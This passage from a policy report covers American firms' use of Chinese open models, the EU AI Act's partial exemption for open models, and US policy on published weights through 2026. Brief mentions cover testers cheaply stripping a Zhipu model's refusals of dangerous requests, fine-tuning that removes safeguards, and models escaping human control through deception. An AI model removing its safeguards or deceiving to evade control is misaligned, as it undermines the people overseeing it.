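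The developers of closed models gave the answers to customers they had failed to identify, though the committees' chairmen call the result "stolen intelligence". Neither a ban on publishing weights nor better security for the weight files would prevent this, so companies have to monitor their customers' accounts. The chairmen also want the government to examine American firms' sales of labelled training data to Chinese laboratories.

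### How many American companies use Chinese models

More Chinese models followed R1. Estimates of how far American companies now rely on them vary widely, depending on who counts and what they count.

OpenRouter, a marketplace that gives developers access to hundreds of models, counts the tokens that pass through it. Its figure for American companies comes from a Chinese financial news report, 华尔街见闻's *接近六成，三倍于年初！美企对中国模型使用量激增*. *Our latest data on China vs. the American AI Labs* uses the spending records of customers of Ramp, a payments company. Menlo Ventures' *2026* (2026) draws on a September survey of nearly 400 American business decision-makers, and Menlo is an investor in Anthropic. The share of spending in that survey that went to Chinese models comes from a Chinese newspaper article, 岳 (2026), *全球企业AI支出达1768亿美元，三年翻了100倍*. The House committees counted downloads.

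| Who counted | What they counted in 2026 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| OpenRouter, in 华尔街见闻 | Tokens that US companies used on its platform, July | About 58% went to Chinese models |
| Ramp | Businesses paying for AI that used a platform offering many models, June | 5.8% |
| Menlo Ventures | Open models' share of US business AI, September | 19% of use, 4% of spending |
| Menlo's survey, in 岳 | Chinese models' share of that open-model spending | 89% |
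| House committees, in Bot Mutiny | Downloads from the main site for open models, over the past year | 41% were of Chinese models |

OpenRouter's 58% is far too high for American business as a whole, because the service attracts developers who compare prices and misses companies that buy directly from OpenAI or Anthropic. Ramp's 5.8% is a rough stand-in, because the platforms it counts also offer American models. *Chinese open-source AI is starting to win over U.S. businesses* (Nolan, 2026) reports that this figure rose to 6.1% in July. More than 96% of the firms that used the platforms also paid OpenAI or Anthropic, so most were adding cheap models rather than replacing expensive ones.

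Price differences explain how open models can make up 19% of use but only 4% of spending in Menlo's figures. Open models cost businesses about $0.13 per million tokens, and closed ones about $0.70. Chinese models would then account for 89% of the spending on open models, or about 3.6% of what American businesses spend on all models.

Even that misses some of the largest users, because a company that downloads a model may pay its developer nothing. IANS reports that Airbnb runs versions of Alibaba's Qwen on American servers to help with about 80,000 exchanges a day between guests and hosts, and that neither Airbnb nor DoorDash had paid a Chinese developer. Anysphere built the main model in its coding tool Cursor on a Moonshot AI model, a fact that became public only when an outside programmer noticed.

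The start-up Lindy moved from Claude to DeepSeek in June and cut the cost of running its models by about 95%, according to 凤凰网's *狂降95%成本！美国大厂疯狂“白嫖”中国AI，背后真相却让人心酸* (2026). The legal technology company Harvey, which Andreessen Horowitz backs, built a model on Moonshot's Kimi K3, and Nolan reports that the model beat leading American systems on complex legal tasks.

### Does dependence on Chinese models matter?

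The House chairmen compare these models to equipment from Huawei and ZTE, Chinese companies whose cheap gear spread through rural American phone networks until Congress had to fund a $5 billion programme to remove it. *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) quotes Mark Montgomery of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, who also sees a familiar Chinese strategy of using state money to eliminate competition.

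The comparison is only partly right. A model running on an American server doesn't have to send anything to China, and the committees accept that this greatly reduces the risk to users' data. Nobody in Beijing can switch off a downloaded copy. DoorDash told investigators that it could replace most of its Chinese models almost immediately, though one built into a larger system might take six months. That is much easier than removing equipment from thousands of towers, and it weakens the claim that supplying free models brings lasting influence.

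Companies that use Chinese models still face some risk. According to Bot Mutiny, independent researchers found that some of these models wrote less secure code when a request mentioned politically sensitive topics, a flaw that ordinary tests may miss. The House Homeland Security Committee also notes that newer Chinese licences require some large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements, and that Beijing has reportedly considered keeping its most advanced models from foreigners. If it did, a company that relied on regular free improvements would be stuck with an ageing model.

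The promise that American companies would publish strong models if the law allowed it has so far gone largely unfulfilled. No federal law forbids them to publish, yet the best American open model came tenth in the ranking that the committees used, behind six Chinese ones. a16z thinks the threat of regulation in 2023 and 2024 put developers off. That may explain a slow start, but the White House has openly supported open models since July 2025. A simpler explanation is that the leading American companies earn far more by keeping their best models closed. The *Joint Investigation Report* (2026) from the House Select Committee on China describes the resulting choice for American businesses between expensive or proprietary American models and cheap, capable Chinese ones.

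The chairmen want the government to help build an American alternative with open weights. They also warn that Zhipu's newest open model can build complete hacking tools on its own, about as well as an American model that Anthropic held back from general release in the spring. Testers cut the Zhipu model's refusals of dangerous requests from about 95% to between 3% and 6%, for an estimated $4,400. An equally capable American open model would have the same weakness, unless its developers found a safeguard that still worked after the weights were published.

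## The European Union and the partial exemption in the AI Act

American officials saw open weights mainly as a matter of security and competition with China. Lawmakers in Brussels were writing a general law on AI and had to decide which of its duties should apply to someone who gives a model away. They changed their answer several times in 2023.

### The Parliament's drafts

The European Commission's 2021 proposal had no rule on open source. Neither did the position that the Council of the EU, which represents the national governments, adopted in December 2022. But the Council extended the law to general-purpose AI, and Open Future's *Undermining the foundation of open source AI?* (2023) argued that this could discourage people from developing such models openly.

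The European Parliament then wrote an exemption for open source and narrowed it. Inside Privacy's *A Preview into the European Parliament's Position on the EU's AI Act* describes a draft of 15 February 2023 that left open-source systems outside the law until someone put them into service or charged for them. The draft of 23 March denied the exemption to general-purpose models, and in April eight open-source organisations asked the Parliament to delete the sentence that did so. New models and chatbots, including GPT-4, Bing and Bard, were appearing as the members negotiated. In March the two lead negotiators, Brando Benifei and Dragoș Tudorache, proposed classing systems like ChatGPT as high-risk.

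The Parliament dropped that idea and wrote Article 28b, a separate list of duties for foundation models. It adopted its position on 14 June by 499 votes to 28, with 93 abstentions, according to GALA (2023).

The adopted text contradicted itself. Article 28b applied to foundation models under free and open-source licences, but a recital said that putting open-source components in a public repository did not place them on the market. *Grassroots innovation in open models*, by Stability AI, the company behind Stable Diffusion, criticised the same contradiction. Article 28b would probably have prevailed, because recitals only help to interpret the binding articles. Open Future also counted six uses of the word "appropriate" in the article, which left developers to guess how much effort was enough.

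Open Future proposed basic duties for every foundation model, including open ones, and heavier duties for models that companies sold or deployed at scale. The open-source groups' joint paper in July built on this idea.

### The paper of 18 November 2023

The Parliament, the Council and the Commission negotiated the final text in closed meetings called trilogues. By October they were considering tiers, with the strictest duties only for the most capable models. Verfassungsblog's *BigTech’s Efforts to Derail the AI Act* (2023) reports that the Parliament and Spain, which chaired the Council, wanted developers to let testers attack "high-impact" models before release and outsiders audit them afterwards. Germany, France and Italy refused on 10 November, and the talks stalled.

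Eight days later the three governments circulated their own plan. According to Agence Europe's *Interinstitutional negotiations on AI*, they wanted a code of conduct for foundation models instead of rules in the Act. Developers would publish a technical sheet on each model, with its intended uses and the results of any bias studies. A European body would write guidelines, and developers would face penalties only after repeatedly breaking the code.

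The governments reasoned that the risk lies in how people apply AI, not in the technology itself. The open-source groups had made a similar argument when they distinguished components from products. But the governments' plan would have exempted closed models too. For example, the Act would have applied to ChatGPT but not to GPT-4, the model underneath it (Meyer, 2023, *Europe’s quest to lead in AI regulation is in serious doubt*).

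This argument works for uses that a model's developer cannot foresee, but less well for flaws that only the developer can find, because a small company that builds a product on GPT-4 can't inspect the model's training data. Verfassungsblog objected that the plan would move the costs of compliance and liability from the largest AI companies to thousands of smaller firms and public agencies. It also dismissed the code as having no sanctions, which was slightly unfair, since the plan allowed them after repeated breaches.

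Axel Voss, a German conservative in the Parliament, rejected the plan. He said that even minimum standards for self-regulation would have to cover transparency, cybersecurity and information for other companies, which the Parliament was already asking for. On 28 November a group of AI experts warned the German government that dropping foundation models could make the Act a "historic failure". Both sides were short of time because the Parliament faced elections the following June.

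### The December agreement

The Commission offered a compromise that kept binding rules but made most of them lighter. One version, the *Compromise proposal on general purpose AI models/general purpose AI systems* (2023), leaked on 6 December. It exempted open models from all of the Act except a short list of duties if the developer used a free licence and published the weights and information on the model's architecture and use. Part of the list, including the duty on copyright, was in square brackets, which negotiators use for unsettled wording. They had apparently not yet agreed whether the copyright duty should apply to open models.

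*EU's AI Act could exclude open-source models from regulation* (Coulter, Mukherjee and Foo, 2023) reported the leak the next day. The headline was right about most open models but not about the largest, because open models with systemic risk would still have to meet all the duties for that category.

The negotiators reached a deal that week. Providers of every general-purpose model would have basic duties on documentation, copyright and training data. Providers of models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP would also have to carry out safety testing and risk management. The deal kept the copyright duty for open models, which had been in brackets in an earlier draft.

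Creative Commons' *EU AI Act Final Version Appears to Include Promising Changes* (2023) welcomed the deal as better for open source than the Parliament's text. Open Future, which had campaigned alongside Creative Commons, was less happy. Its *A Frankenstein-like approach* (2023) argued that the tiers already gave open developers enough room, because a well-run open project writes documentation anyway. It said an extra exemption would let open models be less transparent than closed ones and tempt companies to adopt an open licence just to avoid the paperwork. Open Future wanted to limit the exemption to AI systems and leave models under the tiers.

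The lawmakers kept the exemption but reversed how it worked. The December text exempted open models from the Act except for a list of duties, whereas the final text covers them and lists the duties that don't apply to them. Developers of open models must therefore meet duties that the exemption doesn't mention, such as cooperating with the Commission.

### What an open model escapes

The Act has separate rules for AI systems, such as a chatbot or a program that ranks job applicants, and for the general-purpose models inside them. Article 2(12), which Mishcon de Reya reproduces, exempts systems released under free and open-source licences unless they are high-risk, prohibited or subject to the transparency rules in Article 50. Those rules cover systems that talk to people or generate text and images, so someone who releases an open-source chatbot must still make sure users know it is a machine.

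That leaves very little for the exemption to cover. Linux Foundation Europe points out that the remaining systems, such as spam filters, would have no obligations under the Act even without the exemption. inno3's *Open Source and AI* calls the exemption largely formal.

The rules for models matter more. Article 53(2) exempts open models from two of the four basic duties in Article 53 (European Commission, *Article 53*). Article 54(6) also exempts non-EU developers of open models from appointing a representative in the EU (artificialintelligenceact.eu).

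| Duty | Closed model | Open model | Open model with systemic risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation for the authorities | Yes | No | Yes |
| Information for companies that build on the model | Yes | No | Yes |
| A policy for complying with EU copyright law | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A public summary of the training content | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A representative in the EU, for foreign developers | Yes | No | Yes |
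| Safety testing, risk reduction, incident reports and cybersecurity | Only with systemic risk | No | Yes |

Recital 102 is one of two recitals that explain the partial exemption. It describes a free licence as one that lets people use, change and share the model, and says open models are highly transparent if their developers also publish the weights and information on architecture and use (*Recital 102*, ai-act-law.eu). Lawmakers therefore saw less need for separate documentation.

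According to Recital 104 of the AI Act, two duties remain because publishing a model doesn't necessarily reveal what data the developer trained it on or whether the developer respected copyright. Meyer reports that Europe's creative industries had also lobbied for rules on foundation models, largely because they wanted to know where the training data came from.

Under the same recital, transparency is not a sufficient reason to exempt a model with systemic risk. This follows from the exemption's purpose, which is to waive documents that describe a model. Publishing the weights can't replace testing the model for dangerous abilities and reducing the risk.

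Even for ordinary models, published weights don't replace the documentation that open developers are excused from providing. That documentation covers the training process and test results, which can't be determined from the weights. Open Future's complaint is fair on this point, although a volunteer group gains more from the exemption than the public loses by not having that group's documentation.

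Developers of the largest open models have to do most of the work before publication, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss. Afterwards, guarding the weights against theft makes little sense, and the developer can't fix or withdraw the copies that people already have. The Commission may order a developer to take a model off the market, but that would not remove those copies either. The Act doesn't prohibit open models with systemic risk, but a strict regulator could make them hard to publish.

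### Licences and payment

The Act left open how free a licence must be and what counts as charging for a model. The European Commission answered both questions on 18 July 2025 in its *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models*. The guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them.

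| What the developer does | Effect on the exemption |
|---|---|
| Allows only research or non-commercial use | Lost |
| Requires extra permission above a certain number of users | Lost |
| Lets academics use the model free but charges businesses | Lost |
| Offers the model only on its own site, with fees or advertising | Lost |
| Requires users to buy support before they can use the model | Lost |
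| Requires credit, or the same terms for modified versions | Kept |
| Forbids particular uses that pose a serious risk to safety or rights | Kept, if the limits are proportionate |
| Sells optional support or premium tools alongside a free model | Kept |

The Commission also treats collecting users' personal data as a kind of payment, unless the developer needs the data strictly for security. It is more lenient than the Open Source Initiative on safety limits, so a model can meet the Commission's criteria even if the Initiative would not call it open source.

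The rules on public repositories became somewhat less favourable to open developers. In the 2023 drafts, uploading a component to a public repository did not count as placing it on the market. *Recital 103* now says only that such an upload is not in itself a form of monetisation, and the European Commission's guidelines list uploading a model for public download as a way of placing it on the market. Open developers can still keep the exemption, but they can no longer argue that a model uploaded this way never reached the market.

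The Commission treats people who adapt a model as providers of a new model only if they change it significantly. Its rough test is whether they used more than a third of the original training compute, and fine-tuning usually takes around 1%. This protects ordinary developers, but it also means that someone who strips the safeguards from a powerful model will almost never have a provider's duties under the Act.

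### Three models under the Act

In 2023 the open-source groups used as their example the research models of EleutherAI, a small non-profit developer. The Commission generally regards a model as general-purpose if it took more than 10^23 FLOP to train and can generate language, or images or video from text. EleutherAI's largest model took about 2 × 10^22 FLOP, a fifth of that threshold, so EleutherAI would normally have none of the Act's duties for general-purpose models, although the Commission may make exceptions for smaller models with very broad abilities.

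Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #27* (2025) notes that the Commission's draft guidelines had set a lower threshold of 10^22, half of what EleutherAI used. The Commission also treats a model as one model throughout its development, which should remove the groups' fear that officials would count 154 saved copies of each model as separate models. Developers of research models may be fully or partly exempt whatever the model's size, according to *What Open-Source Developers Need to Know about the EU AI Act's Rules* (2025), a guide on Hugging Face.

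For a mid-sized model, suppose that a start-up trains 24 billion parameters on 8 trillion tokens and publishes the weights under Apache 2.0, a standard free licence. The usual formula gives

6 × (2.4 × 10^10) × (8 × 10^12) ≈ 1.2 × 10^24 FLOP

The start-up's training compute is well above 10^23 floating-point operations and about an eighth of 10^25. The start-up has to write a copyright policy, which must respect rights holders' refusals to let AI developers use their work. It must also publish a summary of its training content on the Commission's template. It doesn't have to prepare technical documentation for the authorities. It can sell access to the same model on its own servers without losing this exemption, because customers can download the weights instead. If it switched to a licence that made businesses pay, it would have to prepare the documentation too.

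Some very capable models fall into the same band. Training DeepSeek's V3 took roughly 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, and R1, which was built from V3, would have reached the threshold for systemic risk only if its additional training had taken twice as much compute as V3's. The Commission can still designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk if its abilities match those of the most advanced models.

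Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model, at about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, is well over the threshold, so the law presumes that it has systemic risk and it gets no exemption. Its licence would disqualify it anyway, because of the clause on companies with more than 700 million monthly users. The Commission gives such a limit as an example of a term that rules out the exemption. The ban on harmful uses in Meta's policy might have been acceptable if it were proportionate.

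The licence matters more for the smaller Llama 3.1 models. Each was trained on about 15 trillion tokens, so the formula gives 7 × 10^23 FLOP for the 8-billion-parameter model and 6 × 10^24 for the 70-billion-parameter model. Because both are below the threshold for systemic risk, a free licence would exempt Meta from the documentation requirements. Under the licence it chose, Meta must produce the same documentation as the developer of a closed model.

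Meta could also contest the classification of its largest model. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a developer may argue that its model doesn't match the abilities of the most advanced ones, and if the Commission agrees, the extra duties end. Meta's model dates from July 2024 and has a good chance of passing that test by now. Meta has time to try, because developers have until 2 August 2027 to bring models that were on the market before August 2025 into line. The Commission doesn't expect them to retrain a model where that is impossible or disproportionate. Meta has also declined to sign the code of practice, which the Commission accepts as a simple way to comply. Signing is voluntary, but the Commission has warned that companies outside the code may get more requests for information.

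### The digital omnibus and enforcement

In 2026 the EU amended the Act through the Digital Omnibus on AI. The omnibus is dated 8 July and was published on 24 July, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026). The Commission's edition of the amended Act marks the passages that the omnibus changed, and none of them are in the exemption in Article 53(2).

The omnibus still affects open systems indirectly. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), it moved the deadlines for high-risk systems to 2027 and 2028 and added new prohibited practices. Neither set of rules exempts open-source systems, so their developers get the extra time and must also follow the new bans.

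Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce the rules on general-purpose models. It can evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026). The Commission's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

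### Who lobbied, and how

Much of the evidence on lobbying comes from Corporate Europe Observatory, a Brussels group that campaigns against corporate influence. It tends to interpret any concession to companies as regulatory capture, but its figures come from official meeting registers and documents that it and its partners obtained from governments.

Corporate Europe Observatory's *Byte by byte* counted 97 meetings on AI that senior Commission officials held in 2023. Of these, 84 were with companies and trade associations, 12 with civil society and one with academics. Members of the Parliament reported 277 meetings on AI, 185 of them with industry. The *Byte by byte* figures put industry's share of the Commission meetings at 87%. Corporate Europe Observatory (2024) later put it at 78%, probably because the later count covered the whole year.

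These figures show that companies had far more access than anyone else, but not what the companies asked for or obtained. The meetings covered the whole Act, including face recognition and hiring software, and "industry" includes companies with opposite interests in open models.

In June 2023 about 150 European companies signed an open letter warning that the Parliament's text would regulate foundation models heavily, whatever people used them for. They expected disproportionate costs and liability risks, and a growing productivity gap with the United States. The letter's organisers included Airbus chairman René Obermann, the investor Jeannette zu Fürstenberg, and Cédric O, France's minister for digital affairs until 2022.

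O became an adviser to Mistral, which started in spring 2023 and raised €105 million within weeks. As a minister in 2022, he had said that Europe needed more AI regulation, even if its rules differed from America's. As an adviser, he wrote that the Parliament's rules would in effect prevent Europeans from building large language models. Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute publicly objected to former ministers lobbying on their old portfolios.

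Mistral's representatives met the head of the Commission's digital department about two months after the company started. They also dined with President Macron. Stanislas Polu of Dust, another start-up invited to the dinner, wrote that the state had announced a policy based on something he had said the week before. He did not identify the policy as the government's position on the AI Act.

The German start-up Aleph Alpha met ministers and state secretaries, including Chancellor Olaf Scholz and the economy minister, Robert Habeck, 12 times between June and November 2023. Its founder, Jonas Andrulis, also attended the cabinet's summer retreat. The campaign group LobbyControl obtained papers in which the company argued that the law should regulate the uses of AI, not the models, and Germany later took this position.

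The similar wording is weak evidence, because the idea was much older than either company. The Commission's 2021 proposal mostly regulated uses, and Microsoft had urged the Commission in March 2023 to focus on applications instead of technology. The governments also had their own reasons. Habeck said Europe's competitiveness depended on developing AI in Europe, and both countries wanted a local company that could compete with OpenAI.

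The change in the governments' position is better evidence. France and Germany were part of the Council when it agreed to some rules for general-purpose AI in December 2022, and Agence Europe called their November 2023 paper a U-turn. In between, O and Aleph Alpha had lobbied intensively, but ChatGPT had also become a sensation, Mistral had been founded, and the Parliament had proposed far stricter duties than the Council's. Any of these could have changed a minister's mind, so the lobbying probably had some effect but can't explain the whole change.

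### What the open-source groups obtained

The open-source groups got most of what they had asked for in July 2023. The final Act places light duties on all general-purpose models and heavier duties on those above a threshold, an approach Open Future called very similar to its proposal. The Act also contains an exemption for open models that the Parliament had refused in June. The groups did worse on the definition of the market, since uploading a model to a repository can now count as placing it on the market.

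It is unclear how much of this the groups caused. They had published the two-level design months before the negotiators took it up in October, so they may have influenced the choice. But large companies also wanted the heavy duties limited to the most powerful models. Microsoft wrote to governments on 13 October that the Act should focus only on "the most capable category of models". The negotiators then went further than Open Future wanted by adding the exemption from documentation, so someone else must have pressed for that. The three governments are plausible candidates, because Coulter and colleagues linked their position to support for local start-ups, but no document shows who proposed the exemption.

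The groups were unlikely to win an exemption for models with systemic risk, and they had not asked for one in July. European rights groups wanted more duties on developers and would have opposed one.

### What Mistral and Aleph Alpha obtained

The two companies failed to get their main demand, an Act without binding rules for models. The governments had wanted a code to replace the Act's duties, but only the idea of a code survived. Developers can now rely on a code of practice to show that they comply. Those who ignore it still have to meet the duties and can be fined.

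The companies had more success in limiting what the rules required. The Parliament had wanted every developer of a foundation model to reduce risks to health, safety, the environment and democracy, but the final Act requires this only of developers of models with systemic risk. It also doesn't require developers to hire outside auditors. In early 2024, Corporate Europe Observatory said that GPT-4 was the only model above the threshold for systemic risk. Arthur Mensch of Mistral told *Le Monde* that the final Act was "perfectly manageable", and Andrulis said that late changes had improved it significantly.

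The companies were satisfied with the changes but may not have caused them. The tiers had been proposed before the November paper, and the American government had also asked for weaker rules on independent experts. Google wanted rules only for the most capable models in high-risk uses. The approaching elections gave the Parliament a reason to settle for less. President Biden's executive order, signed six weeks before the deal, had shown that a government could set a compute threshold and leave most developers alone. The companies and their three governments can safely claim only that, by blocking the talks in November, they made the Parliament accept lighter rules to get a deal.

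Mistral's interest in open models also turned out to be limited. In February 2024 it announced a partnership with Microsoft, which invested €15 million, and its new flagship model was closed. Green members of the Parliament asked the Commission whether Mistral had lobbied as a front for Microsoft. There was no proof that it had, and Mistral had its own reason to oppose the rules, which would have cost it more relative to its size than they would have cost Microsoft.

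By February 2025 the research group Epoch AI had counted 25 models above the threshold of 10^25 FLOP, according to Linux Foundation Europe. One was Mistral Large 2, which Mistral had published with open weights in July 2024, but under a licence that allowed only research and non-commercial use.

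## Washington from the 2023 executive order to the 2026 dispute

Unlike the EU, the United States has no binding law that sets rules for open models. Federal policy on published weights has come from executive orders, agency reports and, often, officials' decisions not to act.

### What President Biden ordered

Biden's executive order of 30 October 2023 introduced the term "dual-use foundation model", and NTIA reproduced the definition in its 2024 report. The model must be trained on broad data, have at least tens of billions of parameters and be useful for many kinds of task. It must also perform very well at tasks that seriously threaten security, the economy or public health, or be easily modified to do so. The order's examples of such tasks were helping non-experts get chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, automating powerful cyberattacks, and escaping human control through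 deception.

This definition suits open weights because it covers models that someone could easily make dangerous, whatever safeguards the developer has added. Officials would therefore judge a model by what an attacker could do with it after fine-tuning. The size condition works less well, because NTIA took it to exclude models with fewer than 10 billion parameters. A small model trained to imitate a large one would fall outside the definition however dangerous it was.

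Developers above the 10^26 FLOP threshold had to tell the government how their safety tests had gone, who held the weights and how the weights were protected. The last two requirements make sense only if the weights are secret. For published weights, Biden only ordered the commerce secretary to collect opinions and advise him within 270 days. The order mentioned both the benefits of publication for innovation and the danger that people would remove safeguards.

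The protests of that autumn can't explain this choice, because Andreessen Horowitz wrote to Biden after he signed the order, and Mozilla's statement came out the same week. Earlier lobbying may have had some effect.

### NTIA's questions and the answers

NTIA published nine groups of questions in the Federal Register (2024) on 26 February and gave the public 30 days to reply. One group covered what "widely available" means, including whether a model should count once, say, 10,000 organisations have it. Others covered how the risks of open models compare with those of closed ones, and what governments could do that would still make sense after the technology changed.

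In the notice, NTIA leaned towards openness. Before asking its questions, it described how open models could help small businesses, scientists and outside auditors, and warned that concentrating access in a few organisations could hinder innovation.

The 332 comments ranged from requests for a near-ban to constitutional objections to any licence. The table compares some of them with the advice NTIA gave in July.

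| Who commented | What they wanted | What NTIA advised |
|---|---|---|
| Center for AI Policy | Keep the weights of high-risk models from becoming widely available | No restriction for now |
| MIRI | Publish powerful models only after demanding tests | Research and monitoring, with no test required before release |
| CDT | Watch for models that cross a threshold of material marginal risk | Set indicators and thresholds, and prepare to act on them |
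| ACLU and other rights groups | Independent audits of systems before and after use | Encourage audits, and compel them "if appropriate" |
| New America's Open Technology Institute | The same rules for open and closed models | Apply audits and disclosure to both |

NTIA considered three approaches: restricting publication, monitoring the models, and accepting or promoting openness. It chose monitoring because the evidence did not show either that restrictions were warranted or that they never would be. It wanted the government to collect and evaluate evidence and, if necessary, act on it, possibly by limiting access to models.

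Its suggested measurements included the lag between a new ability appearing in a leading closed model and in open ones. This lag is how much warning officials have. Suppose a closed model first shows a dangerous ability in January. The government has until October to respond if open models trail by nine months, and until April if they trail by three. There is no warning if an open model gets there first, or if nobody tests the closed model properly.

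NTIA admitted a related weakness in its plan, which was that evidence justifying a restriction might appear only after developers had built or released the dangerous model. Seger and colleagues made the same objection to waiting, and NTIA answered only that better research and monitoring might give earlier warning.

The report also used "foundation model" and "dual-use foundation model" interchangeably, and called Mixtral 8x7b dual-use although nobody had shown that it could help make a weapon. Under a strict reading, the order's definition may have covered no published model in 2024, which would make the decision not to restrict published models much easier.

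### Whose wording NTIA used

NTIA's central idea, marginal risk, came from the academics and had reached the agency before the consultation. The February notice already cited the Stanford policy brief of December 2023 that had proposed the concept. It also cited Seger and colleagues, who wanted some models withheld, to support the claim that open models help organisations with fewer resources.

Some of the report's most favourable language was NTIA's own. In February the agency wrote that open models could help "less resourced actors", and in July it used the same phrase to praise them for bringing such actors in. It also listed nearly the same companies that publish weights in both documents, adding Microsoft in July.

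The civil-society letter of March 2024 and CDT's own filing both called for evidence of marginal risk before any restriction, and the outcome closely matched that position. But NTIA's head, Alan Davidson, had once worked for CDT and Mozilla, which organised the letter, and had run the Open Technology Institute, which signed it. He probably didn't need much persuading in 2024, though the groups may have influenced him years earlier, when he worked for them.

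### The ENFORCE Act

While NTIA was writing its report, members of the House were preparing for the opposite decision. Michael McCaul, the Republican chairman of the Foreign Affairs Committee, introduced the ENFORCE Act in May 2024 with fellow Republican John Moolenaar and Democrats Raja Krishnamoorthi and Susan Wild. The committee approved it 43 to 3 the same month.

American export law largely exempts information and informational materials, and the Commerce Department's rules don't cover most software that anyone can download. The bill would have removed this obstacle to controlling AI systems that seriously threaten national security, which it defined much as Biden had. It would also have let the department require licences when Americans work with foreigners on such systems.

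Open-source advocates objected that requiring a licence to export a published file amounts to requiring a licence to publish it, as Daniel Bernstein had found with his encryption code. The sponsors could fairly answer that the bill itself restricted nothing and only gave officials the power to do so. But a developer deciding whether to spend millions of dollars on an open model would still face a real risk that officials might use that power the next year.

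The House never voted on the bill, and it lapsed when that Congress ended in January 2025. This is poor evidence that the objections succeeded, because Congress passes only a few per cent of the bills its members introduce, and most lapse without anyone defeating them. The committee vote is more informative, because it shows that large majorities of the committee's members from both parties were willing to give the government this power less than a year before DeepSeek published R1.

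### The AI Diffusion Rule

The Biden administration took its last action on model weights on 13 January 2025, when it issued the AI Diffusion Rule. The rule mainly limited how many advanced chips each country could buy. It also required a licence to export the weights of closed models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, but exempted published weights on the grounds that their benefits currently outweighed their risks.

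The rule's second exemption covered any closed model trained with less compute than the most powerful open one. If a company had published a model trained with 3 × 10^26 FLOP, closed models trained with less would have been exempt. This was sensible, since restricting a model's weights achieves little when anyone can download an equally good model. But it also meant that one company could loosen the controls on all the others by publishing a model.

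No well-known open model had yet reached 10^26 FLOP, so the government gave up nothing at the time by granting the exemption. The officials had not decided what to do about a dangerous open model above the threshold.

The Trump administration announced on 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, that it would rescind the rule. It complained that the rule burdened American companies and insulted friendly countries by putting them in a second tier. Neither complaint was about open weights, and the rule's opponents, led by Nvidia, had mostly been fighting over chips.

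### DeepSeek and the AI Action Plan

R1 came out on the day President Trump took office and revoked Biden's order. Members of Congress responded to R1 with bills about Chinese models. Senator Josh Hawley, who had questioned Meta over LLaMA in 2023, proposed the broadest of them nine days later. It would have banned importing AI technology from China or exporting it there, with prison terms for individuals. Critics pointed out that it might make downloading DeepSeek a crime. The export ban might also have applied to Americans who published weights that people in China could download. Neither chamber voted on the bill that year.

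Other bills were narrower. Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Darin LaHood, a Republican, wanted to keep DeepSeek's app off government devices. In June 2025 Moolenaar, Krishnamoorthi and two senators proposed to bar federal agencies from using AI made in hostile countries. The idea got furthest in the annual defence law of December 2025, which required the Pentagon to remove DeepSeek's products from its systems. These measures concerned only the government's own software, so they had little bearing on the dispute over publishing weights.

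*America's AI Action Plan*, which the White House published on 23 July 2025, made support for open models federal policy. It said they help start-ups avoid depending on one supplier, let businesses keep sensitive data in-house, and make rigorous academic research possible. It also argued on strategic grounds that open models could become global standards and that America should supply them. The plan did not oblige developers to publish their models, leaving that decision "fundamentally up to the developer", but it offered cheaper access to computing power.

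Open-source groups and academics had given the first reasons in that list, and Meta and Andreessen Horowitz had given the strategic one. The plan also gave NTIA the new job of bringing companies together to get small businesses using open models. A year earlier, the agency had advised the government to keep watching whether restrictions were needed.

Some supporters of open weights now held office. David Sacks co-signed the plan. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, had recently been a partner at Andreessen Horowitz. J. D. Vance, a former venture investor, had complained in a Senate hearing in July 2024 that large technology companies wanted safety rules to protect their own position. His complaint came days before he became Trump's running mate and before Andreessen and Horowitz endorsed the ticket, so their endorsement did not prompt it.

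### Kimi K3 and the talk of a ban

Inside the administration, other officials kept trying to restrict Chinese open models. Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026) describes four attempts in 2025, citing people close to the discussions:

- The Commerce Department considered adding several Chinese AI companies to its Entity List, a blacklist of foreign organisations.
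- The National Security Agency and the White House cyber office considered an official warning against Chinese models.
- The White House considered an order that would let American companies host Chinese models only if they guaranteed security and accepted liability for any breach.
- The Commerce Department circulated draft rules against Chinese open models, using its powers over supply chains.

According to Axios' sources, officials who feared stifling innovation stopped all four. The Next Web's *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms*, citing Reuters, gives another account of the first. It reports that an interagency committee had approved listing DeepSeek and more than 100 other companies, but that the administration held back for fear of raising tensions. Both accounts could be true, because different officials may have had different motives. But if DeepSeek stayed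 off the list because of trade diplomacy, the defenders of open weights can't be credited with that outcome.

The hosting order would have shifted a form of developer liability to the companies that host models, so an American company running a Chinese model would have been liable for faults it could not see in the weights.

On 16 July 2026, Moonshot AI released Kimi K3. Axios' *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation* (2026) reports that the model beat Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in blind tests of web programming, at roughly 40% lower cost. Moonshot planned to publish the weights on 27 July, so the argument about banning them began before anyone outside the company had them.

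The administration's first complaint came from Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, who accused Moonshot of copying Fable 5 through distillation. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent suggested sanctions, according to The Next Web's *The AI giants just broke with OpenAI and Anthropic on open weights*. Schwartz reported in The Information that the Commerce Department was also investigating whether Moonshot and other Chinese companies had obtained restricted American chips. Just Security, a law and security journal, lists further proposals, including an emergency declaration to block transactions involving Chinese models, disclosure requirements, and summoning companies before hostile congressional committees.

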